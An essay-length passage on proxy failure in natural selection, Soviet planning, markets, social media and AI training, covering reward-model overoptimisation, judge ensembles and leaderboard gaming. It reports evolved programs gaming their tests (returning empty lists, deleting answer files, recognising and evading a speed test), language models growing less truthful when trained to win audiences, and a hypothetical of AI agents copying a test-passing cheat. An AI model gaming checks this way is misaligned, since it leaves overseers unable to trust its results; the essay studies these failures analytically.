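They present this as a hypothesis compatible with McCoy and Haig's. To test it, they suggest checking whether mothers with one copy of a weaker variant of the mother's hormone gene, which is common in some populations, pass it on to more than half of their children. In the exam explanation, selection on mothers keeps the proxy informative but increases the resources needed to produce it, whereas in the gene-pair explanation the hormone need not indicate quality at all.

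### Whether selection can repair a bad proxy

John and colleagues say that selection at a higher level sets a "hard constraint" on such failures. Bartlett, another commentator on their article, objects that selection can remove a bad proxy or preserve a good one, but cannot create or fix one. Bartlett also accuses them of confusing natural selection with deliberate choice. An engineer can keep a part that will be useful only when the rest of the machine is ready, but natural selection cannot favour a trait for a future benefit.

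In their reply, John and colleagues say the constraint is hard to dispute. If a peacock's tail grows too large, the peacock dies. They add that other forces can still shape what evolves within this limit, and that their article already covers some of them, including runaway selection.

The reply argues that a limit exists, which Bartlett's point about repair does not contradict. Hens cannot switch to a better sign of health unless some hens already respond to one, and that variation has to come from mutation or another source. The limit may also be a long way off. Male club-winged manakins, small South American birds, attract females with sounds made by their modified wings. John and colleagues, following the ornithologist Richard Prum, interpret this as a case in which each male gained mates but the species became less able to survive. The limit has not yet eliminated the modified wings,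 and it might do so only through the species' extinction.

### Selecting the fittest or the luckiest

Selection can also go wrong when no organism fakes a signal, simply because success depends partly on luck. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, study this with a model in which each generation goes through the same steps:

- There are N young. Each has an inherited value and a visible trait, which equals the inherited value plus random luck.
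- The K young with the highest visible traits become parents.
- Each parent has N/K offspring. They inherit the parent's inherited value, changed by a random mutation, but not its luck.

The inherited value is the goal, and the visible trait is the proxy. Talyigás and colleagues write the number of parents as K = N^γ, where N is the population size, so a smaller γ means stricter selection. With N = 100,000, a γ of 0.9 gives about 31,600 parents and a γ of 0.1 gives about three. At γ = 0.5, about 316 reproduce, and each has about 316 offspring.

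In the main version, mutations and luck both follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has exponential tails. Suppose all the parents start with the same inherited value, the average size of a mutation is one unit, and luck varies three times as much as mutation. The highest inherited value among 100,000 young will then be about 11 units above the parents' value. The table shows the effect of one round of selection.

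| Number chosen as parents | Average inherited gain of those chosen | Chance that a young with a gain of 11 is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.44 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 93% |
| 316 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.3% |

Choosing the top tenth instead of the top half raises the average gain by nearly two thirds. Stricter selection than that adds almost nothing, because luck accounts for the further increase in visible traits at the very top. It also makes the population likely to lose its best genes. Only a few young have exceptional genes, and most of these have ordinary luck, so some of the far more numerous young with ordinary genes and exceptional luck outrank them.

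The loss matters in later generations, because descendants of the best young would have led the population. In simulations with N = 100,000, Talyigás and colleagues found that adaptation, the average rise in inherited value per generation, sped up as selection became stricter, then slowed as it became stricter still. They call the lenient side of this peak in speed *selection of the fittest*, because the best inherited value always survives selection there, and the strict side, where it never does, *selection of the luckiest*. "Always" and "never" are exact only in the limit of an extremely large population.

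In that limit there is a formula for the best γ, which simplifies to (m − 1)/(m + 1) when luck varies m times as much as mutation and m is a whole number. For m = 3 this is 0.5, so about 316 parents out of 100,000 would be ideal. That is higher than one might expect from the table because the parents differ in their genes after the first generation, and good genes then account for more of the highest visible traits. The ideal is about 46 parents for m = 2 and about 2,150 for m = 5. If luck varies less than mutation, stricter selection always speeds up adaptation. Real populations approach the limit very slowly, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a population of 100,000.

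The peak also appears when mutations and luck are normally distributed, although stricter selection with normal errors never did harm in the earlier example of the employer. The results differ because the employer hires only once. In the model, the individuals chosen are the parents of every later candidate, so a good variant lost to bad luck is lost for all later rounds. A developer who repeatedly trains new versions of a model from the few that scored best on a noisy test faces the same risk.

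Talyigás and colleagues measured genetic diversity by how many generations back two random individuals have a common ancestor. Individuals with a recent common ancestor have had little time to become different. This number grows with the logarithm of the population size when selection favours the fittest, but stays at about m for any population size when selection favours the luckiest. With m = 3, two individuals in a population of a billion would typically share an ancestor about three generations back.

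If the number of parents stays the same, reducing the role of luck lowers diversity at first. Diversity is smallest near the boundary between the two ranges and rises again past it. A breeder who measures more accurately might therefore speed up improvement but lose diversity.

The model follows one trait in an environment that never changes. Talyigás and colleagues found similar behaviour in a version with sexual reproduction, but nobody has yet tested the prediction on living things. The researchers propose testing it by making microbes swim through a tube towards food and letting different fractions of the fastest swimmers reproduce.

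### Evolutionary algorithms

Engineers can run selection inside a computer. An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the best with random changes and repeats. The score comes from a *fitness function*, a formula that someone wrote, so the score is a proxy for what the engineer wants, unlike fitness in nature.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. In one, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose off the ground. Some creatures evolved into long poles with heavy heads. They toppled over head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air and earned a high score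 without jumping.

GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, also exploited its tests. It had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In a different experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and to the other candidates.

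These stories cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose them for being surprising. Many other cases probably went unreported. Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune* notes that researchers usually throw such results away, and mentions a simulated creature that exploited a fault in the physics software to move in physically impossible ways. A wild animal has no equivalent shortcut, because it lives and is tested in the real world.

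### Whether the criterion or the search explains the difference

Krcah's creatures and the lizards both evolved by copying, variation and selection, so this method of search does not by itself prevent gaming. Gaming also occurs without it, since the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied failed under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The written criterion is the more likely cause of gaming.

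Another case from Lehman and colleagues supports this. In some computer experiments with no fitness function, small programs copy themselves and compete for processing time, and the ones that copy faster become more common. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs in one such experiment from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and copy at full speed everywhere else. The experiment had worked without a written criterion until Ofria added one, and selection then produced programs that evaded it.

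The search method still matters. In the model by Talyigás and colleagues, the criterion stays the same, and the number of parents determines whether the best genes survive. An algorithm that breeds from only a few top scorers also tends to lose variety, which is one reason some newer methods reward novelty or keep many different kinds of design. But such changes alone would not have made the jumping score a better measure of jumping.

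A designer cannot escape the problem by simply removing the criterion. Lehman and colleagues note that experiments without a fitness function are usually used to study evolution, not to solve engineering problems. The programs in these experiments cannot fail to meet a goal because nobody has given them one. But a farmer who wants more milk still has to choose which cows to breed, and milk yield then becomes a proxy for a good cow.

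### The lineages that died out

Living species also make selection look more reliable than it is, because many of its failures have gone extinct. Suppose 1,000 lineages of birds evolve harmful runaway ornaments and another 1,000 do not. Every million years, 60% of the remaining ornamented lineages and 10% of the remaining plain ones die out. After three million years, 64 ornamented lineages and 729 plain ones are left. A biologist who studied only these survivors would find runaway ornaments in 8% of them and might conclude that the problem is rare, even though half of the original lineages had it.

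Fossils correct some of this bias, but they seldom preserve preferences, colours or hormones. John and colleagues suggest that extreme ornaments can increase the risk of extinction, but say the idea needs much more research.

Selection may remove some of its worst failures through extinction, which works only because other lineages remain. A plant breeder with a thousand separate lines can lose most of them and still continue, but a government with one health service cannot let that service fail in order to find out that the measure was wrong.

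## Using a market instead of a fixed measure

In a market, a firm can fail without bringing down the rest of its industry, because competitors can serve its customers. Nobody has to define a good product in advance either, because buyers decide that with their own money. The usual comparison is with the Soviet Union, where planners gave factories output targets.

### Soviet output targets

In the best-known story about these targets, planners judge a nail factory by the number of nails it produces, so it makes millions of flimsy, useless ones. The planners switch to total weight, and the factory makes one enormous nail. John and colleagues call the story apocryphal. It was also a Soviet joke, and in the 1950s the satirical magazine Krokodil printed a cartoon that showed a factory's record output as a giant nail hanging from a crane.

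Some real targets seem to have worked in much the same way. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* reports that the chemical industry could not replace its corroding cast-iron pipes with plastic ones because planners set pipe quotas in tons. Any factory that switched to the lighter plastic would have fallen behind its quota.

In *Forging Success* (2010), the economic historian Mark Harrison used Soviet court and party records to study how managers dealt with their targets. Missing a month's target by one per cent could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20–50% of basic salary. Many managers reported goods that did not exist, or counted next month's output early. Customers needed the supplies to meet their own targets and would notice immediately if any were missing, so a supplier often had to persuade its customer to join in the lie.

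Harrison's most dramatic case began in December 1958, when Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. This required meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million in a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the province of Riazan, promised enormous increases, and other regions copied him. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and they counted future deliveries as if they had already happened. Reported deliveries soared, but the promised meat did not reach consumers. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and other regional leaders were disgraced.

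Fraud on this scale was probably unusual. Emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry told researchers that small exaggerations were common but large ones were too dangerous. Between 1943 and 1962, the party's disciplinary commission investigated only 101 complaints of this kind and upheld 88, though it must have missed many cases. But even an honest factory had little reason to care about its customers, because it earned its bonus by making the product, whether or not anyone wanted to use it.

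### Prices and scattered knowledge

A planner who learned that builders were short of medium-sized nails could add a target for them, but would also have to work out how many were needed and do the same for thousands of other products. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planning office could do this well, because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A foreman knows that a machine stands idle on Tuesdays, and a shipping agent knows that a boat is leaving half empty. Such facts are often out of date by the time an office has collected them, and they disappear when it adds them up into totals.

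Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises if a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The higher price gives everyone who uses tin a reason to use less, and hardly any of them need to know why it rose. Those who can replace tin most cheaply cut back most.

A price is still an imperfect measure of need, since it depends on how much money people have as well as what they want. A rich household may pay more for a garden pond than a poor one can pay for drinking water. Hayek's argument explains how a market uses information, but it doesn't show that the existing distribution of money is fair.

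### How firms can succeed without foresight

Markets can work without especially clever managers. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that managers cannot maximise profit when they do not know what their decisions will lead to. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might think they had planned their route well. If someone moved the petrol stations to another road, different travellers would keep going.

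Firms can succeed in the same way. Some survive because they happen to do what customers will pay for. Others copy them, often without knowing which of their habits matter, and some of the copies turn out better by accident.

Alchian stressed that a firm needs only some profit to survive, which may be far less than the maximum. Survival may also be partly luck, as in natural selection. A practice common among successful firms could therefore be useful, harmless, or a waste of money that all their competitors share.

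### The chain of measures inside a firm

A firm cannot pay each employee according to whether the firm survives, so it uses its own proxies. John and colleagues describe how these proxies form a hierarchy. A salesperson may earn a bonus for contacting buyers or signing contracts, while the whole department is judged on total sales.

Suppose a salesperson costs a firm $300 a day, whatever the bonus scheme, and each product costs $100 to make. The table shows one day's results under three schemes.

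| Bonus depends on | Calls | Sales | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed wage) | 40 | 4 | $200 | $800 | $100 |
| Number of calls | 100 | 2 | $200 | $400 | −$100 |
| Sales revenue | 40 | 6 | $150 | $900 | $0 |

Paying salespeople per call leads them to make a lot of short, useless calls. The sales manager, who is responsible for revenue, sees it halve and drops the scheme. Paying them for revenue instead encourages them to offer discounts. The sales manager has no reason to object, because revenue is higher than ever, but the chief executive is responsible for profit and sees that it has vanished.

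The chief executive can game profit too, for example by using cheap parts that break after two years. Profit rises at first, but then customers go elsewhere and the firm may go bankrupt. At every level, the person who chooses a measure is accountable for something closer to the firm's survival than that measure. John and colleagues therefore call market selection a "hard constraint" on proxy failure within a business. They expect proxy failure to be more serious in economies without this constraint.

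The market often constrains gaming only loosely. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. This wasted money, but hardly enough to bankrupt a company. Sales incentives at Wells Fargo led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge, and the bank survived the scandal. John and colleagues suggest that such failures may be visible because new tricks have not yet had time to hurt firms in the market.

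They also note that when real firms use a practice, such as paying fixed wages, economists tend to treat this as evidence that it is the best one available. Alchian's argument does not justify this inference, since a firm with a wasteful scheme can survive if its rivals are no better.

### When profit stops tracking what people need

Even a tight constraint only keeps a firm's internal measures in line with its own success. That success is good for others only if buyers can judge what they are buying, pay the full cost themselves, and are free to go elsewhere. John and colleagues treat *market failure* as a proxy failure in which profit diverges from people's welfare.

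Buyers do not pay the full cost when a product harms someone else. Suppose a factory can make a box of nails for $7, a builder would pay $10 for it, and making it does $5 of damage to people living downstream. The factory and the builder both gain from a sale at $9.50, but the overall result is a loss of $2. A cleaner factory that can make the same box for $9 without the damage would produce an overall gain of $1. But the polluter can charge $8.50 and drive the cleaner factory out of business, so selection removes the better firm.

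George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can be destroyed when buyers cannot judge quality, using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars on offer are good and half are bad. Owners want at least $8,000 for a good one and $4,000 for a bad one, while buyers would pay $10,000 and $5,000. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they will pay no more than the average, $7,500. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the $2,000 gain from each of those sales is lost. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $5,000 or less.

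Buyers may also know what they are getting and regret it afterwards. Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition makes this worse, because somebody will take any opportunity for profit, including one that depends on a human weakness. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells very rich cinnamon rolls in places like airports, where passing travellers can smell them. If its owners had refused on principle to tempt people this way, another company could have done it instead.

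Social media may depend heavily on such weaknesses. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that addiction drives about a third of its use, based on a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults. Paying people to cut down for a while reduced their use even after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their own future use also reduced it, which suggests they had been using the apps more than they wanted to.

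The people who use a product may not be the ones who pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay $3 to watch a documentary, and 1.2 million would each pay 10 cents to watch a quiz show. A broadcaster that charges viewers can earn $3 million from the documentary and $120,000 from the quiz. If advertisers pay 5 cents per viewer instead, the documentary earns $50,000 and the quiz earns $60,000, so the broadcaster shows the quiz. Advertising lets people who could not afford to pay watch too, but the broadcaster earns the same amount from each viewer, however little they value the programme.

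A market of this kind produced feeds ranked by engagement. Platforms chose their own measures, as Facebook did when it decided how many points to give a comment. They sold the resulting attention to advertisers and grew into some of the largest companies in the world. In this case, the market rewarded firms for using the proxy. Platforms usually reply that people are free to leave but choose to stay.

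### Apps that users would pay to shut down

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this reply on more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on giving up the app for four weeks in different circumstances.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
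| Average payment needed when other students have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Users who valued everyone leaving | 60% | 46% |

"Everyone" means all participating students at the same university. A computer would draw an amount of real money to offer a randomly selected student, who would get it only if their earlier answers had accepted a lower amount. Students therefore couldn't raise the payment by asking for more than they really wanted. The researchers said they would carry out a mass departure only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for the departure.

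On these averages, a TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody at their university used the app. If they quit while everyone else stayed, they would lose another $55, leaving them $79 worse off than if nobody used it. The usual way of valuing a product would record a benefit of $55, because it compares using TikTok with being left out. It would not account for how TikTok's popularity makes being left out so unpleasant.

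The students' explanations support this. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The researchers also asked about map apps, which people can give up without being excluded from anything. Only 5% wanted a world without map apps, so the results do not simply reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

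The sample probably overstates how many students feel trapped. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to have liked the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Even 39% is a lot for a product that people use by choice. Many students benefited from the apps, though. The experiment also cannot show how older adults or children would answer.

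A company in this position can gain by making life worse for people who do not use its product. The researchers' later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), points out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X hides full threads. These restrictions may attract users without improving the service for anyone.

Competing apps do not solve the problem if people can move to them only as a group, because one dissatisfied user cannot make the others move. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán found that people valued other social apps substantially more when TikTok was banned for everyone than when they gave it up alone, partly because they expected their friends and video creators to move too.

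### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience and measured how the training affected the models' honesty. The models, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians, and social media posts about real news articles.

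For each product, politician or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the simulated people chose. In the method shown in the table, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. The trained model then competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new examples of each task, and a separate model checked the messages for false claims.

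| Model and task | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention it. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. Populist campaign language and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models.

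The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other increases in the table are all smaller than two percentage points. The link between winning and lying is also less consistent than the paper's summary implies. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

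El and Zou checked one result with real people by asking which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925, or 56%, so training on simulated customers had made the pitches more persuasive to humans.

But none of these customers, simulated or human, received a product. A real buyer who finds that the case is not silicone can return it, post a bad review and avoid the seller in future. The experiment left this out, so it is closer to training on a reward model than to a full market. It is better evidence about political messages and news posts, because most readers never find out whether the number of deaths in a post was correct.

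### Changing the rules of the market

Defenders of markets acknowledge many of these failures, but they would address them by changing the rules so that profit tracks welfare more closely, not by giving a planner a target. For pollution, the standard proposal is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the damage the pollution causes. In the nail example, a tax of $5 a box raises the polluter's cost from $7 to $12. The cleaner factory can still make a box for $9, so it can now undercut the polluter.

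A tax also keeps the advantage Hayek described. Suppose two factories each emit 10 tons of a pollutant. One can cut its emissions for $2 a ton and the other for $8. With a tax of $5 a ton, the first factory spends $20 to cut all its emissions, and the second pays the tax. A planner who didn't know these costs might order each factory to cut half. Emissions would fall by the same 10 tons, but the cuts would cost $50.

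Other failures need different rules. The owner of a good second-hand car can offer a guarantee that would be too expensive for the owner of a bad one, and a court can enforce it. El and Zou note that false product claims like the one about silicone may already break American consumer law, so enforcing existing rules might solve much of the problem in sales.

For social media, Bursztyn and colleagues favour rules against features that mainly punish people for staying away, and changes to default notification settings. They also suggest that groups could agree to take breaks together. Some of the researchers have founded a company that organises such breaks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They think a modest tax on use might help, but warn that it could make the apps less valuable to people who enjoy them. They doubt that breaking up the large platforms would help, since people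 could feel just as much pressure to join several smaller ones.

Rules need measurements too, and firms can game those. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A regulator still has a narrower task than a planner, because it only has to measure the harm and can leave buyers to judge the rest of the product. This defence of markets is convincing for pollution and fraud, where most people agree on what the harm is. It is weaker for social media, because a tax on time spent in an app would treat an hour of talking to a friend the same as an hour of scrolling that the user regrets. To tax only the regretted hour, somebody would have to decide which uses of the app people ought to want.

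## Adding safeguards to a designed measure

Anyone who writes a tax, a bonus scheme or a reward has to use a designed measure, but they can add versions of four features that selection and markets have and a fixed formula lacks. First, many buyers judge a product separately. Second, when one firm or lineage fails, others that work differently remain. Third, the conditions for success change as customers, rivals and predators change. Fourth, a buyer or a peahen who relies on an unreliable sign of quality suffers for it.

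### Several reward models instead of one

Training exploits the errors of a reward model, so one safeguard is to use several models, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that they make different errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a weight w times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

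Suppose five models each give a good answer 6 points, but give a nonsense answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 15. The nonsense answer has the higher average, 7 against 6, because one model badly overrates it. Ranking by lowest score puts the good answer ahead, 6 to 5. Penalising disagreement also puts it ahead. With w = 0.5, the nonsense answer loses 8 points and falls to −1, while the good answer stays at 6.

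Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" model stands in for human raters. In some runs they also reversed a quarter of the gold model's judgements, because human raters disagree about that often. When ensembles of five reward models picked the best of 12,500 answers, the gold scores of their picks were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher with the reversed judgements. With the reversed judgements, taking a plain average of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final score.

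Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences collected from people. They trained five base models from scratch, differing only in their random starting values and sample of text, then made five reward models from each and used these to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when five built on the same base had picked it, and 90% when five built on different bases had picked it.

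Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so combining their scores could not prevent them.

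### How many independent judges a panel contains

If n judges make equally large errors and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

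The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The panel seems to have added almost nothing over the best single model, which scored 71.8%, but Kohli used the correct answers to identify that model. Someone without those answers would have had to choose a model blindly, and the nine models averaged only about 67.5%. A panel is therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust. On two other sets of questions, though, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

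Disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a simple substitution. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

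In one test on school mathematics problems, a small model generated 32 answers to each problem and the judges picked one. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct pick on 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than with single judges. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the panel picked a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available.

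A panel of judges can still fail as training continues. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four models from different families judged the mathematics of a model in training. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, but then fell while the panel's average score kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern. As a panel grows, the model trained on it approaches the best possible model if the judges' errors average out to zero, but if the judges share a bias, it approaches the model that best fits that bias.

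### Public votes on chatbots

Human voters might be more independent. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. Companies and journalists came to treat its ranking as the standard, so a high place was valuable.

With so many voters, one person's unusual taste has little effect on a model's score. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

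Suppose 27 versions are equally good, each with a true score of 1,200, and the measured scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. If only the highest measured score is published, it will average about 1,220, which is 20 points too high even if every voter judged honestly.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within normal statistical error. It also said any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

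LMArena was right about the statistical error, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that error. However, two copies cannot show how much Meta gained, and Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

Private testing also gives companies more examples of what visitors ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks.

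The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may still test several versions privately. But if a model collected its votes before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes remove the effect of a lucky first score, but they don't help if the company picked a version because voters prefer its style, even though it is no more useful. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three, and to publish every score permanently. Readers could then see that a model was the best of 27 and discount its score accordingly.

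### Keeping different solutions

A search that keeps only the highest scorers can get stuck. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. When they scored robots by how close they finished to the exit, the robots gathered in dead ends near it, because the route to the exit first led away from it. Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewarded a robot for finishing far from where others had finished, regardless of its distance from the exit. Once many robots had finished in the dead ends, only finishing somewhere new earned a high score. Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when robots were scored by distance to the exit.

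Novelty search suits a walled maze, where a robot eventually runs out of useless places to explore. In an open field, it could go on finding new useless places indefinitely. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune proposed a compromise in 2015 called MAP-Elites, which keeps the score but lets each solution compete only with similar ones:

1. Choose a few features that describe a solution, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide their possible values into a grid.
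2. Create some random solutions, score them, and put each in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a solution from the grid at random and make a slightly changed copy.
4. Score the copy and find its cell. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times.

The method produces a varied collection of good solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues used it in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. In simulation, they collected about 13,000 gaits that differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. When they damaged the real robot's legs, it had more than the single fastest gait to try. It tested promising gaits from the collection and found one that worked in less than two minutes.

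But each cell still uses the same score. If Peter Krcah had sorted his simulated jumpers by weight, he might have ended up with light, medium and heavy poles that all toppled over instead of jumping. After he corrected the score, the collection would have made it easier to find a real jumper if one of the cells contained something close to one.

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits proxy failure. If universities use different standards to hire researchers, for example, a trick that inflates publication counts will not fool all of them. This is a good reason to keep several standards in use, but calling diversity "the answer" is too strong, because the universities that were fooled still need some other evidence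 of good research to discover their mistake.

### When agents copy one another

Using many agents does not provide variety if they copy one another. Suppose 100 AI agents work on similar tasks, and one finds a way to pass the tests without doing the work. Agents working separately would each have to find the trick themselves, but if they can read each other's results, some may copy it once they see it accepted. The designer then has fewer than 100 separate attempts, because many of the agents have repeated the same mistake.

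An evaluator who rejects a cheat but leaves it in a shared log may still spread it, because other agents could learn the trick just by seeing it. It is safer to keep agents from seeing each other's work until they have finished, although this also prevents them from sharing good ideas. The same precaution applies to a panel of AI judges, whose votes are less informative if each judge can read the others' verdicts first.

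### Changing the measure

People can study a fixed formula for years, looking for weaknesses. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses four ways to make this harder: secrecy, randomisation, choosing the measure afterwards, and using several different measures. The first three make rewards less predictable, and people may see them as unfair.

Exams rely on secrecy. Students know the subject but not the questions, so they have to study all of it. If they didn't know the subject either, they wouldn't know what to study. People tend to work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so it works best when its designer uses it once and then replaces it. Secrecy is unfair to people without inside knowledge, such as students whose teachers don't know which types of question usually come up.

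Choosing the measure at random makes gaming less profitable. Suppose an employee can earn a $1,000 bonus for doing well on one measure. Gaming a measure takes $300 worth of effort, while doing the job properly takes $600 worth and improves all five measures the firm might use. The table shows the employee's average gain after subtracting the effort.

| Employee's choice | Firm announces one measure | Firm draws one of five at the end of the year |
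|---|---|---|
| Game one measure | $700 | −$100 |
| Game all five | −$500 | −$500 |
| Do the job properly | $400 | $400 |

The draw makes honest work the best choice, but an employee who did well on four measures could lose the bonus because the firm drew the fifth. The draw also fails if one trick, such as falsifying the records, improves all five measures at once. Those gaming a measure can also use chance. According to Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes, Charles Ofria later gave random inputs to the programs that had learned to recognise his test. The programs evolved to hide their speed at random, only some of the time, so some of the fast ones still passed the test.

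A designer who chooses the measure or its weights after the fact can ignore results that people have gamed. But people can't know for sure in advance what will earn a reward, feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can favour their friends. Manheim suggests announcing the procedure beforehand, allowing changes only to a published list of measures, and leaving the decision to an outsider.

Using several measures is more predictable, because everyone can see the list. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school some reason to keep teaching it. However, the designer has to protect every new measure against gaming, and people may find it harder to tell what matters most. Adding exams in more subjects also doesn't stop students from cheating in exams.

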